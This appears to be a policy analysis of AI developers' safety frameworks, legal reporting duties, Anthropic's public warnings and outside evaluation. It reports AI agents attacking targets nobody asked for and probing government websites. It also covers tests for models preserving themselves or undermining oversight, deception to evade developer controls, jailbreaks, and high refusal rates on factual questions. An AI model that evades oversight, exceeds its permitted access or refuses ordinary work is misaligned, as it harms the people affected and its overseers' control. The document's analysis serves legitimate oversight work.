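|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of telling a government** | "The development of safe AI" | "Safety of frontier AI" | Same as 3.0 |
| **Putting work on hold** | A response plan "may involve" holding back release or further development | No such line | No such line |
| **Example of when Google may lower its recommended security** | Similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Similar models are publicly available with weaker security | Same as 3.0 |
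| **Threshold for faster AI research** | Substantially faster progress, such as double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than historical rates | Same as 3.0 |
| **Ability to evade oversight and undermine human control** | Critical level | Critical level, for illustration only | Tracked level |

The line about putting work on hold was weak, but it was the only place where Google DeepMind openly considered stopping development because safeguards were not ready. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 make further development depend on security, which is narrower than the promise to halt development that Google signed in Seoul.

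The change in the last row affects the clause on governments, which applies only to critical levels. Under version 2.0, a model that might undermine human control could trigger the clause, and the same was arguably true under version 3.0. In version 3.1 Google moved that ability to a tracked level, so the clause, read literally, no longer covers it. Google may not have intended this, since the same revision introduced regular risk assessments for such models. Even so, a government would probably want to know about a model that its developer might not be able to control.

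Google also removed the example of doubling from its threshold for faster research, which made the threshold harder to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Without a figure in the threshold, outsiders cannot tell how much acceleration Google would consider significant.

Version 3.1 is stricter in other ways. Google raised its recommended security for the three misuse levels to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also removed "for example" from its conditions for accepting a risk, so the conditions now read more like requirements.

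### Safeguards that depend on other developers

In both recent versions, Google writes that some of its safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It also calls its recommended security levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them, wording that dates from version 2.0.

This is roughly true of theft when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can pick the one with the worst security. It is less true of a company in the lead. If Google had the only model that could automate AI research, its security would matter a great deal whatever its competitors did.

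Google may treat its security as adequate if it matches the security of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles", even if that falls short of its own recommendation. For example, if Google recommends security level 3 for a new model and the only comparable competing model is at level 2, Google could stay at level 2 and still consider the risk acceptable. Google does not threaten to drop its safeguards if others refuse to adopt them.

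Google can also take competitors into account when it releases a model. If a similarly capable public model has weak protections against misuse, Google considers the added risk of its own release likely to be low. Unlike OpenAI in its adjustment clause, Google does not promise to acknowledge this publicly or to remain more protective than its competitor.

Google does not consider competitors' models when it assesses the protections for releasing a model that can accelerate AI research. This is sensible because the argument about marginal risk holds only for misuse.

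Google recommends security level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but emphasises that the frontier AI field must take this on "as a whole". Unlike Anthropic, Google does not separate what it will do alone from what it recommends to the industry, so it is unclear whether it would meet level 4 if nobody else did.

### Legal duties to report

Three sets of rules require developers to report incidents whether or not they think reporting would help. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Google has also signed the EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary but sets out a way to comply with the binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

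| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Injury or death after theft of the weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
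| **RAISE Act** | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Serious incidents, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and major security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

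The European penalty is far larger for a company of Google's size. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and 3 percent of that is about $12 billion.

If thieves copied a model's weights, the EU code would require a report within five days, even if nobody had yet been hurt. California's law would require a report only if the theft had led to injury or death.

California requires developers to report one danger even if no one has been hurt, namely a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

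### Dangers found before an incident

These rules mostly require a company to report incidents that have already happened. If a test showed that an unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but nobody had stolen the model or used it to hurt anyone, the company would have no incident to report in California, New York or Europe.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. But the risk in this example comes from what outsiders could do with the model, and a summary about internal use might not mention that. Even if the summary did cover that risk, the state might not receive it for months.

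In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 computing operations in training. The Commission would then know that a large model existed, but not that it was dangerous. The detailed risk report is due only around the time the developer puts the model on the European market.

The best argument for Google DeepMind's clause is that it applies when a model shows a dangerous ability, even if no one has been injured. Its vague wording would matter less if the law required developers to report dangerous test results promptly, but at present a government may depend on the developer's goodwill to learn of them.

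The recipients also have different powers. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to stop a developer's work, though the office can pass reports on to the federal government.

### The US government's response in September 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites that summer. It warned the agencies involved, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The Department of Education said it had found no evidence of impact on its website or databases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said that nobody had accessed nonpublic information.

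Those agencies could look for damage and improve their own security, but neither supervises how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI chose on its own to pause training within hours of the disclosure. The agencies heard about the incidents because their websites were affected. A warning about a dangerous unreleased model would have to go to an authority with some power over AI developers.

The same week, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. Trump later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that those who wanted to stop its progress did so because it was far ahead of China. Condon does not present these remarks as a reply to OpenAI's warning, so they do not show that the government rejected it. They do suggest that the government would not have agreed to a general slowdown if a developer had asked for one that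 week.

Yet the same government had acted quickly against a single product in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. A developer would therefore have struggled to predict how the government would respond to a private warning.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

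1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
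4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

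In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response to the recent AI failures. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility".

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that several of the companies already had many of these controls. The Hugging Face breach showed that the controls had not always worked. An outside auditor might catch such a weakness earlier. For Google, the accord also partly addresses the GovAI researcher's complaint about outside accountability, because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has now endorsed independent audits and a board committee with a definite role.

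But none of the accord's four layers requires a company to tell the government about a danger. The auditor and the internal teams report to the board, which can keep their findings private even if they reveal a serious risk. The layers also don't include a threshold at which a company must stop work.

### If a government knows and does nothing

Google's framework includes no next step if a government ignores the company's warning. Google "may also consider" informing other outside organisations, but it does not commit to contacting another government or waiting for an answer.

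Pausing work while a government considers a warning can matter more than sending the warning. Suppose that each month of work on a model adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. The developer warns a government, which takes six months to decide and has a one-in-four chance of ordering a stop. If the government doesn't order one, the developer carries on.

| What the developer does | Risk added over one year |
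|---|---|
| Says nothing and keeps working | 2.4 points |
| Warns the government and keeps working | 2.1 points |
| Warns the government and stops until it decides | 0.9 points |

The warning alone removes only 0.3 points, because the government may not act and half the year has passed by the time it decides. Stopping during those six months removes another 1.2 points. Some of that reduction only postpones the risk unless the developer uses the time to build better safeguards. The example does not include anything competitors do while the developer waits.

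A company can hold a model back without an order. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that, the day after the accord, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being. But restricting a release is easier than stopping development, and Google's framework treats the two very differently.

A warning could also backfire, because a government worried about China might see a model capable of powerful cyberattacks as an advantage and press the developer to continue its work or hand over the model. That risk is a reason to think carefully about which officials to tell and how much technical detail to give them. It is a weaker reason to stay silent, since a government with a serious interest in AI may find out anyway.

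If the first authority does nothing, the developer could approach legislators or an allied government, which may have different priorities. Secrecy rules might limit what the developer can share abroad. It could also tell the public, at the risk of alarming people about a danger it cannot fully describe.

Google could make its clause much stronger by naming a recipient and a deadline, and by promising to suspend work on the model until the authority replied or a fixed period, such as 60 days, had passed. It could also promise whom it would tell next. The time limit would prevent a government from holding up Google's work indefinitely by failing to answer.

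## Anthropic's public warnings

A developer that cannot rely on governments or competitors can also warn the public. Anthropic described this option in March 2023, six months before it published its first safety framework. In 2026, it issued a series of warnings about the pace of AI.

### The alarm Anthropic described in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

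In the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather the strongest evidence it could that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe. It would also "sound the alarm", so that governments and other institutions could join in an effort to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, that effort might instead go into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime".

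Anthropic did not specify what would trigger this commitment, when it would decide which scenario it was in, or who would make that decision. It expected the failure of safety techniques to be "a key indicator" that the problem was insoluble, but did not say which techniques would have to fail, or how badly. It also warned that the signs "may be sudden and hard to spot". Without a date for the decision, Anthropic could go on collecting evidence indefinitely. Because it named no judge, the decision would fall to Anthropic itself, which has a great deal to lose from it.

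Anthropic wrote that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. But it also argued that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of danger, so being ready to sound the alarm gave it a reason to keep building them.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the statement, Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. He wrote that the company's founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster, and that a claim that they would resist this incentive needed a long justification. He also wanted to know why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic and how the company would deal with governments.

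The statement described Anthropic's strategy and promised firmer commitments later. Anthropic turned the idea of pausing into a detailed policy that September, but it never wrote one for sounding the alarm. Its 2024 escape clause did include a promise to acknowledge the overall risk from AI if the company lowered its safeguards.

### The June 2026 report

In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed a 38-page essay by Amodei about the "real danger" of superhuman AI. Anthropic published its own warning, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June. Citing internal data, it reported that Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May. It warned that if the trend continued, AI might design its own successors, and people might lose control of it.

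Anthropic wrote that slowing AI down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, and that the world should have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. It warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It described a pause by one laboratory as "achievable immediately" but said it "accomplishes much less", because it would change who led without starting the wider deliberation that was missing. Anthropic gave no evidence for the last claim.

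The report described a joint stop by leading laboratories in several countries, each able to check on the others. It did not propose a particular law for any particular government.

Anthropic promised to research ways of checking whether developers have slowed down or paused, to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies, and to publish the results. It predicted, but did not promise, that it would pause or slow down itself, writing that "we expect that we would" do so if such checks existed and the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge whether those conditions had been met, although it acknowledged that a credible pause needs all three.

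Reactions to the warning were mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called it "absolutely right" but said Anthropic had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* was more sceptical, noting that a few weeks earlier the company had called its Mythos model too powerful to release publicly. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

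No developer is known to have slowed down because of the report. In late July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in an open letter for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter shows that many people inside the industry shared the concern, but not that Anthropic's report had persuaded them.

### The September essay

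On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, having previously wanted only the option of one. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

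He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he argued that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei asked AI companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require this. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. He also asked democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

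Anthropic committed only to the first request, promising to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the company could keep its promise without delaying a model.

The heads of OpenAI and xAI responded favourably, but President Trump did not. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later he called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and said he would call a vote on regulation "if we had the solution".

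The essay had some effect. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said it had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said he had spoken that same night with Senator Amy Klobuchar about their bill, which would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. They were already working on the bill, so the essay at most added urgency.

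Congress still did not act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

### The November outline

At the end of November, Amodei published an outline for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The outline was aimed at Congress and was more specific than the earlier requests.

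He also held that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and that a company that complied with the law should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Both positions would leave Anthropic exposed to rules other than the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic needed to restate the first of these positions because of a bill it had proposed in October. The bill would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed until then. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Anthropic's head of public affairs later retreated from parts of the bill, and that the changes increased distrust in Washington.

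Amodei described several actions, including a delay to Anthropic's next model, as "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", which he hoped to formalise over time. Anthropic had therefore done more than in September, but had not promised to do the same again. By early December, Congress had had less than a week to respond.

### Marketing, or an attempt to shape the rules

David Sacks replied to the September essay that if Anthropic and OpenAI really believe AI is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, instead of a system of government approvals.

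This does not show that the warnings are insincere. A factory owner can honestly support a pollution law and still not want to be the only one who pays for filters. But a company that feared disaster within a year would probably make some sacrifices without waiting for a law, and in September Anthropic had offered very little. Its delay in November partly met Sacks's challenge. Amodei answers that liability should continue but is not enough to ensure safety.

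Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of essays by technology executives, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's commercial ambitions come first, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. He would prefer that regulators enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

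Others share this suspicion for different reasons. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs to keep its place in an industry with only a few leading firms. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

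Karpf and Noah both want AI regulated, and they disagree with Amodei mostly about who should write the rules. A company can be right about a danger and still propose a remedy that serves its own interests, so evidence of self-interest is a better reason to distrust Anthropic's proposed legislation than to ignore its warnings.

The proposals differ in how much they would burden Anthropic. Mandatory testing would require little new work, because the company already tests its models. The October bill would have spared it some obligations by overriding state laws. The November outline is harder to explain as self-interest. Its limit on recursive self-improvement would most restrict the companies closest to achieving it, and Anthropic had just told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Still, if the limit slowed every leading company equally, it would also help Anthropic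 keep its position.

### What insiders know

The best reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that AI companies have evidence nobody else has. Public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up building the next one. In June, for example, Anthropic published results from an internal test in which a model tries to make AI training code run faster. In May 2025 its best model made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. If Anthropic had kept such results to itself, outsiders would have learned of the trend later, if at all.

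This reply is weaker because Anthropic chooses which evidence to publish. The company was fairly open about the limits of its June data, though. It reported that its engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated how much more productive they were.

Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic disclosed this second figure in a footnote, and a reader who missed it could easily conclude that AI already had better research judgement than people.

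Anthropic's handling of its own incidents that autumn was less reassuring. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company informed officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. One official told Curi, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. Even if so, a company that asks people to trust its private evidence should be especially quick to disclose anything embarrassing in it.

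Anthropic's warnings are more credible when rivals agree with them. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Pachocki had access to different internal evidence and little reason to help Anthropic sell its products. But large companies may share an interest in rules that suit them, so his agreement is better evidence that the danger is real than that a particular remedy is right.

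### Whether repeated alarms lose force

Amodei also published an essay in June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was at least the fifth major warning from him or his company in eleven months. In it, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that Anthropic had filed a draft for its stock market listing that month and released Claude Fable 5 that week.

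By October, many people in Washington were tired of hearing from AI executives. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Lawmakers told Curi that executives switched between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Amodei's essays do both. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

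Specific predictions carry a further risk. If no swarm of agents has taken over the internet by September 2027, critics will probably cite Amodei's warning as a false alarm, even though he wrote only that it could happen. Companies might have prevented it by taking more care, but afterwards it can be hard to tell whether a warning worked or was mistaken.

Public opinion does not show whether the warnings worked. Curi cites a poll in which a majority of Americans considered AI bad for society, so Anthropic was addressing a public that already had many doubts. People also worry about jobs and data centres, and a single poll cannot separate the effect of those worries from the effect of an essay.

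### Warnings that cost something

A company's warning should be more persuasive if the company would be unlikely to give it without being worried. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is severe.

| What the company does | Chance it does this if the danger is severe | Chance it does this if not | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
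| Publishes an essay | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Holds back its best model for many months | 50% | 5% | 71% |

The essay changes the listener's mind only slightly, because the company might well have published it for publicity or to influence regulation even if it were not worried. (The estimate rises from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.27.) More essays would add little for the same reason, unless they contained new evidence. The long delay is much more convincing, even though a worried company is less likely to choose it than to publish an essay.

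Anthropic's delay in November was a step in this direction. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". But outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have finished the model and whether the model was ready.

The warnings also annoyed senators and officials in a government that had ordered one of Anthropic's products off the market in June. That would be an unlikely aim for a marketing campaign, but some of the annoyance came from the late disclosure and the October bill.

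A warning that hurts the company's own interests is mainly evidence that the company believes what it says. The company could still be wrong about the danger. Such a warning also would not satisfy Karpf, who already accepts that Amodei is sincere and objects to letting AI companies decide how the industry should be governed.

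## Sharing safety findings with competitors and evaluators

A public warning only helps if it leads a government or a competitor to act. A developer can also give competitors something they can use immediately, such as a working filter, a description of an attack or an account of a training mistake. It can show its evidence to outside evaluators too, who can check its claims and publish what they find.

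Sharing is attractive as a fallback because rivals do not have to agree to slow down. In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls from about 9.6 percent to 7.8 percent if one company quits. If that company instead stays in business and shares a safeguard that cuts the risk from each of the other four by a quarter, the total falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.985⁴, or about 7.7 percent, which is slightly lower than if it quit. But if only one of the four adopts the safeguard, the total is still about 9.1 percent.

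Developers currently use five main channels:

| Channel | What the developer shares | Who receives it | Must it share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum agreement** | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other member companies | No |
| **Cross-testing in 2025** | Access to its models | One competitor, which published its results | No |
| **Incident reports** | What went wrong and why | The public | No, though some laws require reports to authorities |
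| **Risk Reports** | Evidence and reasoning about its models' risks | The public, with redactions, and sometimes outside reviewers | Yes, under Anthropic's own policy |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Internal data, tools and staff time | Evaluators, who publish their conclusions | Anthropic has promised access but can redact |

### Sharing between companies

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats, including who is attacking and how; and worrying capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

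Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to share under its information-sharing agreement. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* calls the exchange voluntary and says that the members' experts and lawyers helped set its scope. In a *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. Outsiders cannot check how useful this was. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it.

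The same comment makes a good case for a private channel by arguing that a company's lawyers and press officers may let it show rivals research that they would not let it publish. But this channel leaves out xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers, including the three that the Future of Life Institute found had no published safety framework, which may have the most to learn.

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and published their results on 27 August.

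Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery of users, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to preserve themselves or undermine oversight. It found the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini about as well aligned as its own, or better. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 had some problem with flattery.

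OpenAI found in tests that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to provoke mistakes, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but made more things up.

A competitor's tests are valuable because a company can unintentionally train its models to do well on its own tests. They also let each company compare its models with a rival's under the same conditions, a comparison Anthropic would need before it could judge whether its competitors were careful. However, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, those models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Neither company had promised to repeat the exercise,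 and their 2026 plan for a similar arrangement collapsed.

### Learning from published reports

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that sharing details privately with competitors is very hard, both socially and legally, and that past attempts to run a private exchange have struggled. Researchers at AI companies often tell her that they read other companies' papers and risk reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but they rarely find enough detail to copy the work.

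OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the break-in, and METR published its findings in late August 2026. The report was more detailed than most. METR explained its methods but withheld its prompts and code, though Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Amodei drew on the report in September when he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own.

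OpenAI could have disclosed less of this. Incident-reporting laws require developers to report to authorities, which may not pass on the technical details a competitor would need to avoid the same failure.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are more regular, since its Responsible Scaling Policy requires one every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers of the company's models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly.

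These reports can be frank about mistakes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 report covered several, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and failing to monitor unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources. A competitor that trains its models in a similar way could check whether it has made the same mistakes.

Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to obey the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from the public or respect privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. It must also arrange an outside review of any heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, and of any other report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. The reviewer sees almost the entire report and judges whether the redactions were reasonable. This judgment is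 normally public, but it can be private if the Trust requested the review.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on less capable models. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

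A company that promises to disclose every redaction can still keep evidence private by leaving it out of its report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had only summarised.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was technically accurate, but it didn't show how close the company was to two.

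### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could notice a difference like that before publication. Amodei compared the role to that of bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He wanted evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the company's finished models and how it trains them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides equipment and workspace for the team's six members. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

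Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. This is a sensible compromise, but it means the public must place much of its trust in the evaluator instead of the company. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, and Anthropic lists this as a requirement, but they may still depend on the company's goodwill for access.

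Embedded evaluators give competitors less direct benefit than a published safeguard does. Their main benefit is that they could verify a company's claim to be careful or to have slowed down. Anthropic's promises in Appendix A depend on this kind of knowledge about its rivals, which it cannot get if only Anthropic admits evaluators.

### What sharing can give away

Safety research can also make AI more capable. A method that stops an AI agent from cheating on its tasks would make the agent both safer and more useful, and its developer might then give it more work with less supervision. In the five-developer example, a safeguard that cuts each rival's risk by a quarter has no net benefit if it also speeds up the rivals' work enough to raise that risk by a third (0.75 × 1.33 is about 1).

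Some safety findings can help attackers. If a company publicly describes a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it, anyone who reads the description can use it. Sharing findings privately reduces this risk, but it also means the information can be stolen from more places. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that works with several frontier companies would be an especially attractive target.

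Competition law is a further obstacle. A jailbreak reveals little about a company's commercial plans, so sharing one should be fairly safe legally. Sharing training schedules and release dates is riskier, because companies could use them to compete less. But a developer would need that information to know whether a rival had slowed down.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information responsibly. It also notes that a developer may voluntarily brief a government about a new capability or early test results. Legal protection would help most with this kind of early sharing, when a company has reason for concern but no incident to report yet.

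### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its largest recent study of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

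Anthropic showed METR its benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa considers it especially useful to know when models became available to most employees. A model can speed up research inside the company long before the public hears of it, and Anthropic never releases some models.

METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and partway through, it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about that division. The check would have been valuable because a company that says it is using extra time for safety should be able to show that it is using its computing power for safety too.

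Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and easily graded results. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the result depended heavily on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

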